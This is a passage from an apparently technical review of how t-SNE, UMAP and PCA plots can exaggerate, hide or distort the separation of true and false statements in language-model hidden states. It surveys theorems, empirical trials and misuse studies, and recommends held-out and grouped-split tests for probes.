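Private dimensions like these are artificial, but independent noise in many dimensions has roughly the same effect. If each of $m$ dimensions adds noise of the same variance, the noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, with a relative spread of about $\sqrt{2/m}$, or 2.2 percent for 4,096 dimensions. If the noise adds 100 on average, that amount would vary by only about 2.2 from pair to pair, well below the difference of 8 between the groups. The silhouette score would fall to 0.04, but the map would still correctly show two groups. t-SNE can filter out noise because of the same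 property that lets it make a faint grouping look strong.

The filter has limits, because noise that adds 1,000 on average would still vary by about 22 from pair to pair, and roughly three in ten of a statement's 30 nearest neighbours would come from the wrong group. In the earlier example, with a gap of 4 standard deviations and independent noise in all 4,096 dimensions, a difference in truth value adds 16 to squared distances that average about 8,200 and vary by about 180. About 55 percent of a statement's 30 nearest neighbours would share its label, compared with 50 percent by chance, so a t-SNE map would almost certainly mix true and false statements even though one direction separates them almost perfectly. With the same gap in 100 dimensions, the share would be roughly 80 percent. Reducing the data with PCA first, as van der Maaten and Hinton did (to 30 dimensions), can therefore reveal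 a grouping by removing noise, or hide one if it removes the truth direction.

### Different data with the same map

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) turn this property into general theorems in *t-SNE exaggerates clusters, provably*. They credit Lee and Verleysen with describing it in 2011. Their first theorem covers any dataset that is divided into groups of at least two points and has a well-defined silhouette score. For any fraction, such as a hundredth, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's and whose possible t-SNE maps are exactly the same at every perplexity. The possible maps are all the layouts at which the algorithm could stop because small movements of the dots no longer reduce the divergence. A map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can therefore come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

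They also built such an "impostor" from real data on 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The impostor's clusters were far weaker than the original's by silhouette score, but its t-SNE map looked essentially the same.

In a 2026 conference talk on the work, Bergam and colleagues said that a clustered map does not mean that the data are clustered. This is true if "clustered" means a high silhouette score or similar. But the impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as before, and a clustering method that uses only this order would find the same groups. And in thousands of dimensions, groups with a silhouette score near 0 can still be separated with a nearly perfect AUROC. The theorem shows that the map cannot be used to judge how strong a grouping is, so a wide white gap in a t-SNE plot does not support a claim that a model separates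 truth from falsehood strongly.

Their next theorem shows that almost identical datasets can produce very different maps. For any two maps that t-SNE can produce from a given number of points, such as one with two tight clusters and one with a shapeless blob, there are two datasets that produce them and whose corresponding squared distances differ by less than 1 percent, or by less than any smaller margin. Both datasets are close to a regular simplex, an arrangement in which all points are equally far apart. t-SNE ignores overall scale and any constant added to the squared distances, so tiny differences between nearly equal distances can determine the whole map. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 points, obtaining strikingly different maps by changing the distances of a regular simplex by at most 1 percent.

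This result shows what can happen when the differences are chosen for the purpose. It doesn't mean that every dataset is so fragile. Hidden states would be most at risk if they varied independently in all 4,096 dimensions, since their squared distances would then differ by only about 2 percent. With an effective dimension of 100, they would differ by about 14 percent, so changes of 1 percent would matter much less. Bergam and colleagues also found that reducing the data with PCA first breaks the exact invariance, though datasets with very different silhouette scores could still produce similar maps.

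### One point that hides two groups

The theorems on impostors concern maps that exaggerate groups, but Bergam and colleagues also found a simple way to make t-SNE hide real ones. They drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear groups. When they added one point at the average of all the others and ran t-SNE again, the two groups disappeared. The extra point changed almost nothing on a PCA plot of the same data.

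The effect depends on the data having many dimensions. If each of the 2,000 numbers has a variance of 1, two points in the same cloud have a squared distance of about 4,000. The centre has no noise, so its squared distance to each point is only a little over 2,000, which makes it the nearest neighbour of every point in both clouds. At a perplexity of 30, each point would give roughly half its neighbour probability to the centre. Concentrating probability on one point lowers the perplexity, so the algorithm must compensate by widening $\sigma_i$ until hundreds of other points share the remainder. The difference between the two clouds then has much less effect on the probabilities, and all 400 dots are tied to the centre and only weakly to their own group.

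Bergam and colleagues prove that at a perplexity of 1, where each point counts only its nearest neighbour, t-SNE can lose all information about whether the data has groups. One of their datasets has no groups, and another has two groups with a silhouette score of 0.42. After one point is added at the centre of each dataset, t-SNE minimises exactly the same divergence for both. Nobody would normally choose a perplexity of 1, but the experiment shows that the problem also occurs at higher values.

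They tried similar additions on a dataset of 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics (business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology), each converted into 1,024 numbers by the language model RoBERTa. To make central points, they averaged the centres of broad clusters with the averages of ten randomly chosen articles. Adding 220 of these points, about a tenth of the dataset, could halve the silhouette score of the original articles on the t-SNE map. Adding 1,100 points far from all the articles caused no comparable drop.

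Researchers are unlikely to add an average hidden state to a true/false dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how often published maps miss a real grouping. But it gives a second reason, besides noise, why mixed colours on a t-SNE map are weak evidence that the model does not distinguish truth from falsehood. A single central point has far less effect on PCA or on a probe trained on the full hidden states.

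### Why outliers move inward

The far-away points did little damage because t-SNE placed them in the existing clusters. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, the gap between any one dot and all the others is at most about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest of the map (or 3.3 units, if that diameter is below 1). This holds however extreme the point is in the full space. In their experiments, the gap seldom exceeded a fifth of the diameter.

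In t-SNE, a point's own neighbour probabilities always add up to 1, even if its nearest neighbour is extremely distant. After the symmetric averaging, every point therefore has a total weight of at least $1/2n$. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this minimum in their 2008 paper because an outlier would otherwise have almost no influence on the divergence, and its place on the map would be arbitrary. But this minimum also pulls the outlier towards the other points on the map.

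To illustrate how t-SNE can hide outliers, Bergam and colleagues use a sample of 5,050 credit card records, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. In a true/false dataset, the outliers might be a few statements in another language or with a formatting error. PCA's first component could mainly separate these from the other statements, so the researcher would at least see them. On a t-SNE map they could go unnoticed at the edge of one of the coloured groups.

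### What earlier proofs guarantee

Before this work, theorists had mostly asked whether groups in the data still appear as groups on the map. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that they do when the data come from a mixture of well-separated log-concave distributions. Log-concave distributions are a broad family of single-peaked shapes that includes the bell curve. Other researchers have proved that, for large datasets, t-SNE's early exaggeration phase becomes equivalent to spectral clustering, an established method for finding groups.

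In the original t-SNE paper, van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 6,000 handwritten digits, using the similarities among all 60,000 in the collection. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest digit had an error rate of 5.13 percent on the map and 5.75 percent on the original 784 pixel values. t-SNE had no access to the labels, so the map had preserved the neighbourhoods well.

These results are consistent with those of Bergam and colleagues. Under the 2018 theorem, if the data are well separated, the map shows groups. Inferring separation in the data from groups in a published plot requires the converse, which is false for the measures of separation that Bergam and colleagues studied. The theorem also requires the separation to be strong. Bergam and colleagues cite Yang and others (2021), who found real datasets with good clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning.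 Those datasets did not meet the theorem's conditions.

### When few of the statements are false

PCA loses a truth direction when one label is rare, because the gap between true and false statements then contributes little variance. Rare labels cause a different problem in t-SNE. Suppose only 20 of the 400 statements are false and the perplexity is 30. Each false statement has only 19 other false statements as possible neighbours, and 19 probabilities can have a perplexity of at most 19. To reach 30, t-SNE must treat some true statements as neighbours too, even if they are far away and the false ones are all close together.

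How much probability must it give them? The least possible amount occurs when it spreads its probability evenly within each label. If $t$ is the share that goes to the 380 true statements, the entropy is then

$$-t\log_2 t-(1-t)\log_2(1-t)+(1-t)\log_2 19+t\log_2 380,$$

and it must equal $\log_2 30$. The solution is about 7 percent. The same calculation gives these minimum shares for other datasets of 400:

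| False statements | Perplexity 30 | Perplexity 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 4% |
| 20 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 19% | 29% |
| 5 | 30% | 40% |

These forced ties pull the rare group towards the common one. They need not erase it, however, since most of the probability can still stay within the group. Van der Maaten and Hinton mapped 400 photographs of 40 people, ten of each, at a perplexity of 40. Each photograph had to give at least a quarter of its probability to photographs of other people, but the map still revealed most individuals as groups. (Some people's photographs split in two, usually because they had turned their head, changed expression or put on glasses. These are groups that have nothing to do with the label.)

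As with PCA, the problem is most likely to arise with a model's own answers, because a model that gets 95 percent of 400 questions right gives only 20 false answers. Lowering the perplexity below 19 would remove the forced ties, but low perplexities can break pure noise into clumps.

### How UMAP weights neighbours

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but the calculation itself resembles t-SNE. It finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each statement and gives neighbour $j$ of statement $i$ the weight

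$$w_{i\to j}=\exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d$ is the ordinary distance, not its square, and $\rho_i$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour. All statements outside the $k$ nearest get a weight of 0. The algorithm chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights add up to $\log_2 k$, which is 3.9 for the default $k$ of 15. If the two directions of a pair have weights $a$ and $b$, the pair's final weight is $a+b-ab$.

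Because UMAP subtracts $\rho_i$ from each distance, adding the same constant to every distance doesn't change the weights. If a statement's nearest neighbours are at distances of 5, 6 and 8, the subtraction leaves 0, 1 and 3. Distances of 105, 106 and 108 would give the same result. The nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1 no matter how far away it is, so even an outlier is firmly attached to at least one other point.

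UMAP is only approximately invariant to the constant that high-dimensional noise adds to squared distances. For example, squared distances of 2, 4 and 10 correspond to distances of 1.41, 2 and 3.16, and subtracting the smallest distance leaves 0, 0.59 and 1.75. If 1,000 is added to each squared distance, the same subtraction leaves 0, 0.032 and 0.126. UMAP compensates for the overall shrinkage with a smaller $\sigma_i$, so only the ratio between the last two values changes, from about 1:3 to 1:4. The order of the neighbours stays the same.

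Bergam and colleagues repeated their experiments with UMAP and found that it shares many of t-SNE's weaknesses. Their impostor for the blood cells gave much the same clusters, though in different positions. Small changes to nearly equal distances again produced very different maps. A single central point did less harm than in t-SNE, but several could change the clusters considerably. UMAP also tended to place outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE usually left them at the edge.

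### Neighbours and spacing

The number of neighbours $k$, which the software calls n_neighbors, is one of the two settings that most affect how a UMAP plot looks. It determines which statements have ties at all. Small values show fine detail and tend to break the data into many pieces, while large values give more weight to the overall shape. McInnes and colleagues warn that with small values UMAP can produce apparent structure from random noise. They also advise care with fewer than 500 data points, a range that includes the running example's 400 statements, because the software uses approximations that work less well on small datasets.

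Class balance also affects which neighbours a point has. The UMAP software counts each point as its own first neighbour, so the default of 15 leaves 14 others. If a dataset has only ten false statements, each has at most nine other false statements as neighbours, so at least five of the 14 must be true.

The other setting, min_dist, controls how closely the dots can pack together on the map and does not affect the neighbour weights. Lower values produce tighter clumps. The *UMAP API Guide* for umap-learn, the standard software, gives the default as 0.1. McInnes and colleagues call min_dist "an essentially aesthetic parameter". Two researchers with the same data and neighbour weights could therefore publish different maps, one with compact clusters and the other with diffuse ones. Silhouette scores computed from the two maps would differ, even though the language model was the same.

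### The loss that UMAP actually minimises

According to the 2018 paper, UMAP arranges the dots so that their similarities on the map match the neighbour weights. If $w_{ij}$ is the final weight of a pair and $v_{ij}$ its similarity on the map, the published loss is, apart from a constant,

$$-\sum_{i\neq j}\left[w_{ij}\log v_{ij}+(1-w_{ij})\log(1-v_{ij})\right].$$

The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. Computing the repulsion for every pair would be slow, so each time the software pulls two neighbours together, it pushes one of them away from only a few randomly chosen points, five by default.

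Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out what this shortcut does on average. The attraction has the strength that the published loss prescribes, but the repulsion is far weaker. Its weight for a pair is not $1-w_{ij}$, which is 1 for most pairs, but

$$r_{ij}=\frac{(d_i+d_j)\,m}{2n},$$

where $d_i$ is the sum of statement $i$'s weights, $m$ is the number of random points and $n$ is the size of the dataset. For a large set of cells from the worm *C. elegans*, the published weight averaged 0.9999, while the actual one never exceeded 0.0043.

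The weaker repulsion changes each pair's target similarity on the map from $w_{ij}$ to $w_{ij}/(w_{ij}+r_{ij})$. With 400 statements and default settings, $r_{ij}$ is about 0.05, so a pair with a weight of 0.1 has a target of 0.67, and a pair with a weight of 0.5 has a target of 0.91. With 20,000 statements, even the pair with a weight of 0.1 has a target of 0.99. In large datasets, UMAP thus treats nearly all neighbours as equally close.

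Damrich and Hamprecht checked this by reversing the weights of the worm cells, so that each cell's most distant listed neighbour had the largest weight and its nearest the smallest. The resulting map was about as good as the original, and in their view perhaps better. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points scattered evenly over a flat ring, using the points' original positions as the starting layout. The data were already two-dimensional, so UMAP did not need to move the points, but it contracted the ring almost to a thin line.

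A UMAP plot is therefore close to a drawing of a list of neighbours. If true statements mostly have true neighbours and false statements mostly have false ones, the plot will tend to separate the two groups, and that separation reflects the full space. The compactness of each group is mostly a product of the method. Statements that vary a good deal in the full space can end up in a thin line on the map, which makes the groups look more uniform than they are.

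### When UMAP is given the labels

UMAP also has a supervised mode, which uses the labels to draw the map. Passing the labels to the software along with the data turns it on. umap-learn's *UMAP for Supervised Dimension Reduction and Metric Learning* compares the two modes on 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The ordinary map mixed coats, shirts and pullovers, but the classes separated cleanly when the labels were used. The documentation says this is expected because "we gave the algorithm all the class information".

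The labels change the neighbour weights. By default, the software treats two items with different labels as if they were 5 units further apart. Weights fall exponentially with distance, so this multiplies the weight of a tie between them by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, before the software rescales the weights. Suppose someone labelled the 400 statements by tossing a coin. About seven of each statement's 14 neighbours would share its label by chance. Those ties would keep their strength while the other seven lost more than 99 percent of theirs, so the map would tend to pull apart two groups that differ only in the coin toss. An axis fitted to random labels has the same effect. Readers can't tell from the picture whether the software received the labels, and the method is called UMAP either way, so they can only find out from the methods section or the code.

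Supervised maps can still provide evidence if they include new items. The software can add unlabelled points to a finished map. In the clothing example, most new pictures landed in the right class, though some T-shirts landed among the shirts and some pullovers among the coats. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, new statements would land on the side matching their label only about half the time.

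## Trials on data with known structure, and surveys of how the plots are used

The theorems about t-SNE and UMAP describe what can happen, sometimes with specially constructed data. To see what happens with more ordinary data, researchers have used these methods to plot data whose structure they already knew.

### What perplexity does to noise and to real groups

The best-known trials are in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016). One trial used 500 points drawn from a single bell curve in 100 dimensions, so the data contained no groups. At a perplexity of 2, the map showed what looked like dramatic clusters, but at 30 the points were spread fairly evenly.

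In a true/false dataset, most clumps of this kind would be recognisable as noise because they would contain both colours. But some would be all one colour by chance. If 400 statements with random labels broke up into 80 clumps of five, each clump would have a 1 in 16 chance of being all one colour, so about five would be. A reader could easily mistake these for special kinds of truth or falsehood.

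Two real, well-separated groups remained visible at every perplexity tried between 5 and 50, although their shapes changed a lot. They merged at 100, which was too high because perplexity should be smaller than the number of points. Stopping the algorithm too early squeezed the groups into lines or single dots.

When one group was ten times as spread out as the other, t-SNE drew them about equally large. This happens because t-SNE gives each point its own width $\sigma_i$, which grows with the spread of the point's group. A compact cluster of false statements on a t-SNE plot is therefore no evidence that a model represents false statements more uniformly than true ones.

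Gaps between groups were nearly as unreliable. Wattenberg and colleagues made three groups of 50 points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the map showed this arrangement well, but at lower values the three groups looked equally far apart. With 200 points per group, no perplexity they tried showed the arrangement. Forced ties, like those of a rare label, probably explain the difference. At a perplexity of 50, each point in a group of 50 must have ties to points outside its group, mostly in the nearer of the other two. Points in a group of 200 need no such ties, and the weights between distant groups are close to zero however far apart they are. The same would be true of the running example, with 200 statements per label and a perplexity of 30, if its true and false statements formed well-separated groups.

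Another trial used two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions with the same centre, one 50 times as tightly packed as the other. At a perplexity of 30, the map showed the tighter group inside the looser one but greatly exaggerated the tighter group's size. At a perplexity of 50, the outer group became a ring. Since both groups are symmetric around the same point, no single direction could separate new points drawn from them with an AUROC above 0.5. A t-SNE map of true and false statements can therefore show two distinct groups even when there is no truth direction.

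### The starting layout

The starting layout also affects the final map. In 2019, Becht and colleagues reported that UMAP preserved the overall arrangement of cell data better than t-SNE and gave more consistent maps. Kobak and Linderman (2021) showed in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* that the difference came from the starting layouts. Becht and colleagues had started t-SNE from random positions and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that computes a rough layout from the list of neighbours.

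The first test used 7,000 points around a slightly noisy circle. From a random start, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangle with several tears. Both results were far closer to the original circle when t-SNE started from a PCA map and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps.

They then repeated Becht and colleagues' comparison on three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. One score was the correlation between distances on the map and distances in the full space. The other was the correlation between the dots' coordinates on a map of the whole dataset and their coordinates on maps of random subsamples.

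| Method and starting layout | Distances preserved | Layout reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.28 to 0.66 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| UMAP, random | 0.14 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.98 |

The starting layout mattered far more than the choice between t-SNE and UMAP. Both algorithms pull close neighbours together but do little to correct the overall arrangement. In one UMAP plot of mouse cells that started from a random layout, the T cells ended up in more than one place. False statements could likewise appear as two clusters when they form only one group in the full space.

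Starting t-SNE from the PCA coordinates avoids much of this problem, but it also makes the t-SNE map depend on the PCA map. If true and false statements separate along PC1, they begin on opposite sides of the t-SNE map, so the two plots are not independent evidence about the overall arrangement.

### Real groups that the map misses

Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, tested whether t-SNE can miss groups that exist. They collected five datasets, ranging from 58,000 sensor readings to 11 million simulated particle collisions, in which strong neighbour ties were much denser within groups than between them. t-SNE showed the main groups in none of the five. Three of the maps were each a diamond full of small fragments, one was nearly a ball, and the paper describes the fifth as "just a hairball".

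On the three smallest datasets, the researchers tried perplexities from 10 to 150, different versions of t-SNE's similarity curve and two other algorithms for arranging the dots. None of these revealed the main groups. A competing method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, showed them clearly, but its layouts scored worse on the divergence that t-SNE minimises. The problem was therefore t-SNE's objective, and a more thorough search for the best layout would not have helped. Even the smallest dataset had 58,000 items, so it is unclear how often t-SNE misses the main groups in a few hundred or a few thousand statements.

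PCA can fail to separate groups that t-SNE separates. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, drew 5,000 points from ten well-separated, equally spaced groups in ten dimensions. The groups overlapped heavily on the PCA map. The centres of ten equally spaced groups spread equally in nine directions, so a two-dimensional PCA map can show only two-ninths of the variance between them. t-SNE separated the groups but placed some in a ring around others, which was meaningless because every pair of groups was equally far apart.

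### The dispute in single-cell biology

Single-cell biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and routinely publish t-SNE or UMAP maps coloured by cell type. Their dispute over these maps has produced the most detailed test so far of how much we can infer about the original high-dimensional data when the colours on a map are separate.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared maps of several datasets, most of them from mice, with the original data. They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full space and again on the map, and on average the two lists shared fewer than 14 cells. They also ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the full space.

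Their comparison of mouse embryos grown inside and outside the womb is the closest to a true/false plot, because its cells have only two labels. After one kind of processing, cells from the two conditions were well mixed in the full space, but the UMAP plot made them look more separate. After another, some populations did not mix at all in the full space, but the plot showed the two conditions as well mixed.

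Some of their other findings also apply to true/false maps:

- When they placed evenly scattered random points on a finished UMAP map of cells, the points took on the cells' cluster structure. A new statement that lands inside a cluster does not necessarily resemble the statements there.
- On a map of handwritten digits, some digits lay inside the clusters of others. The order in which software draws the dots can hide this, for example if it draws all the red dots on top of the blue ones.
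- Common software passes the same list of neighbours to the clustering algorithm and to the map, so a map that agrees with the clusters is not an independent check on them.

An elephant-shaped plot drew the most attention. Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange the cells in that shape while preserving the distances between them as well as possible. They then scored the elephant and the t-SNE and UMAP maps on how well each preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant did about as well as the other maps, and better on the spread within types. They concluded that the shapes on such maps are arbitrary.

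Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but disputed the conclusion. Both scores depend on distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not aim to preserve, and neither measures whether the cell types are separated. The paper added four measures of neighbourhoods and groups. On t-SNE and UMAP maps, more than 90 percent of a cell's ten nearest neighbours were of its own type, compared with less than 62 percent on the elephant and on PCA maps. More than 15 percent of those neighbours were also among the cell's ten nearest neighbours in the full space, compared with less than 5 percent on the elephant and PCA maps. The t-SNE and UMAP maps also had silhouette scores at least 0.3 higher, and clusters found on them matched the cell types better.

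The biologists who published the data had used clustering to define the cell types, so the test risked being circular. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated a dataset with known types, and only t-SNE and UMAP separated them.

Both sides found that the maps lose most of a cell's exact neighbours, and both advise against calculating further results from map coordinates. Lause and colleagues argue that cells of the same type mostly replace the lost neighbours, so the maps preserve the groups. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which researchers should then check in the full-dimensional data. Chari and Pachter consider the maps counterproductive even for this purpose, because users cannot tell which features are real without analysing that data first.

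Some of the evidence also conflicts. Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours predicted its label less well on the map than in higher dimensions, while Lause and colleagues found that neighbours on the map predicted it about as well as those in the full space, or better. Chari and Pachter used 50 neighbours and Lause and colleagues used ten, on partly different datasets. Lause and colleagues also replied only to the elephant argument, not to the two-colour embryo comparison.

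The case for using the maps is stronger for cell types than for truth. Biologists often define cell types by clustering, but the labels "true" and "false" come from outside the model, and the hidden states may not form one cluster for each. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Classes are Not Clusters* that one labelled class can split into several clusters in the full space and that several classes can share a cluster. A map that groups statements by topic and mixes true ones with false ones may therefore be accurate.

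Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the full space. Bergam and colleagues call this kind of rise exaggeration, but Lause and colleagues took it as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are unreliable for identifying groups.

Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, accepts that UMAP is a powerful tool for exploring data but objects to publishing the plots, because readers can easily misinterpret them. De Bodt and colleagues, however, value published maps for letting readers inspect the data.

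### Laying many runs over one another

t-SNE and UMAP both make random choices, so two runs on the same data can give different maps, but a paper normally prints only one. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (August 2026) measured how much the maps differ. They ran UMAP with default settings up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets, but only ten times on the two largest. The datasets ranged from 100 points to 11 million. One, a collection of face photographs, has 400 rows and 4,096 columns, the same size as the running example. Another holds about 5,000 word vectors from the language model OLMo 2, but none consists of true and false statements.

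A map has no natural orientation, so Nylund and colleagues shifted, rotated and rescaled each one to fit a reference map as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch, called the Procrustes distance, varied greatly between datasets. For 200 points arranged in circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

To get a more dependable map, they aligned all the runs and gave each point its median position. For the circles, this median map recovered the clusters in the original data. Across the 31 datasets, median maps scored about as well as single runs on most quality measures, so the main benefit is that nobody can pick a favourable run.

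Repeated runs can also show which parts of a map to trust. One display draws ellipses around each point's average position, and the larger ellipse covers about 98.9 percent of the point's positions across runs. On a dataset of human movements recorded by smartphones, points in two clusters had small ellipses, a third group moved more between runs, and some points between the first two clusters had very large ellipses. On a true/false map, this display would show whether statements that fall between the two colours in one run do so in every run.

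A stable map can still be wrong. When points were drawn from a single bell curve in three dimensions, all 1,000 runs of UMAP produced almost the same map, with meaningless dense and sparse areas. Repeating a run changes the algorithm's random choices but not the data, so any accidental pattern in the data comes back every time.

Nylund and colleagues therefore also changed the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some of the points. Adding 1 or 5 percent noise weakened the false patterns without much effect on the quality scores. Larger changes made the maps worse at preserving close neighbours but often better at showing the overall arrangement. Neither repeated runs nor small changes to the data would expose a confound. If all the false statements were longer than the true ones, a split caused by length would appear in every run, even with a little added noise.

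### How researchers use the maps in practice

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, counted 21,249 papers published between 2013 and 2023 that cited at least one of 78 dimensionality reduction methods. The most cited were t-SNE, PCA and UMAP. They also read 71 papers closely, 20 each from biology and chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics. PCA was by far the most common method in this sample.

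In their text, 46 of the 71 papers (65 percent) compared several clusters on the map. The papers most often used maps to confirm something rather than to explore. For example, one team measured 41 honey samples with an electronic "tongue" and took the separation of the groups on a PCA map as confirmation that the device could recognise which flowers the honey came from. Researchers often use plots of true and false statements in the same way. Cashman and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on all the dimensions may be better for confirmation, because the map discards information.

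They describe misuse as common but give no overall percentage. Their examples include reading meaning into the distances between clusters on t-SNE and UMAP maps, and running statistical tests on data already reduced by PCA. They also criticise using PCA to look for clusters. Papers often failed to report settings such as perplexity, so readers could not tell whether researchers had chosen them to get the picture they wanted.

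*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the study of interactive tools for exploring data, and counted cases of misuse. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. A paper misused a method if it relied on the method to examine structure that it does not aim to preserve. By this definition, t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging the distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters, or how well labelled classes separate. Readers of a true/false plot make the last of these judgements.

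About half of the papers that used PCA or multidimensional scaling, an older method that tries to preserve distances, misused the method. UMAP had the highest rate of misuse, and t-SNE had the most cases. The pattern was similar among papers published after *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* appeared. Of all the papers, 44 percent didn't explain why they chose their method.

These figures measure whether the method suited the task, not whether the paper reached a false conclusion. They also depend on judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two people who classified the papers scored 0.62 for agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The list of suitable tasks is also open to dispute. It includes finding outliers with t-SNE, based on a user study, although Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show how extreme an outlier is.

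Interviews with 12 researchers who use these methods suggest why the misuse persists. Five said it was hard to choose a final plot because the results varied so much with the settings, and three of those five did not know how to choose the settings properly. Three participants used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise a less familiar method.

Neither survey covers research on language models, so neither measures how often plots of true and false statements are misused. Cashman and colleagues excluded computer science, mathematics and engineering, and Jeon and colleagues searched only visualization journals and conferences.

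## Statistical tests that compare the plot with the full data

Researchers can check for most of these problems with the hidden states and labels they already have from making the plot. The tests below use the running example of 200 cities, with one true and one false statement about each.

### Plotting statements that did not shape the axis

An axis fitted to random labels can separate them by several standard deviations, but only for the dots that went into the fit. To avoid this, the researcher splits the 200 cities into two halves, A and B. Half A settles every choice that could favour a clean picture, including the layer, the token, the axis and the settings. Only the statements in half B appear on the plot. If the axis runs between the two group means, a statement in half B has the score

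$$s_i=(\bar{x}_{\text{true},A}-\bar{x}_{\text{false},A})\cdot(x_i-\mu_A),$$

where all three averages come from half A. For a PCA map, half A supplies the components and the average in the same way.

t-SNE has no formula for placing new statements, so the researcher chooses the layer and perplexity on half A and then runs t-SNE afresh on half B. A fresh run is also safer for ordinary UMAP. UMAP can add points to a finished map, but Chari and Pachter found that even random points then took on the map's clusters.

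If half B separates too, the split is not a product of the fitting. The AUROC on half B measures its strength, with some sampling error. When the axis has nothing to do with the labels, the AUROC for $n_1$ true and $n_0$ false statements varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1n_0}}.$$

For 100 of each this is 0.041, so an AUROC of 0.56 would be unremarkable.

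The protection lasts only while half B is not used in any decision. Statisticians use the term "double dipping" for choosing a question and answering it with the same data, and *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about the practice back to the 1940s. Researchers can easily do it by accident. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives removing outliers as an example, so a researcher who drops a few oddly placed statements from half B has already used half B to make the plot look better.

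A confound passes this test easily. If the false statements are longer in half A, they are probably longer in half B as well.

### Keeping related statements together

The split is by city because two statements about the same city are not independent. "The city of Beijing is in China" and "The city of Beijing is in France" share most of their words, so their hidden states are likely to be close. A random split of the 400 statements would separate about half of these pairs.

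*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) shows how randomly splitting paired data can distort a probe's accuracy. The training data were 852 hidden states from pairs of prompts, in which one prompt contradicted what the model had learned and the other did not. With a random split, a probe at layer 8 had a held-out accuracy of 0.244, far worse than guessing. The other prompt in a test item's pair was often in the training data with the opposite label. Keeping the pairs together raised the accuracy to 0.56.

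A random split between training and test data instead overstates a detector's performance when related items tend to have the same label. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) had models answer each question ten times. If 75 percent of the answers go into the training data at random, the chance that a question has answers in both the training and test data is $1-0.75^{10}-0.25^{10}$, or about 94 percent. A detector can then do well by recognising questions that the model usually gets wrong. The random split raised AUROCs by up to 0.13 compared with a split that kept all answers to a question together. One existing detector scored 0.81 instead of 0.68.

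Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, found a similar effect with a classifier modelled on Aiersilan's. Their dataset has several questions about each person. With Llama, the AUROC was 0.90 when the same people could appear in both training and test data, and 0.77 when they could not (0.73 according to the paper's text). Some of the drop may come from a difference in method, because the evaluation that kept people separate used cross-validation and the other used single held-out sets.

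Grouping does not always affect the result much. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to flag errors, and keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 for each of five models. A researcher has to try both splits to find out whether grouping makes a difference.

Splitting by city tests whether the axis works for new cities. Testing whether it works for new wordings or subjects requires holding out a whole template or subject. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) did both with medical exam questions in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, always keeping the right and wrong answers to a question on the same side of the split. Their probes averaged an AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in the original textbook style. Rewriting those questions as clinical notes, patients'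 questions or casual chat lowered the AUROC by about 0.10. In a separate comparison, moving to unseen medical specialties lowered it by only 0.03. Moving to two other medical exam datasets lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21. Testing on held-out items from the same dataset may therefore overstate how general an axis is.

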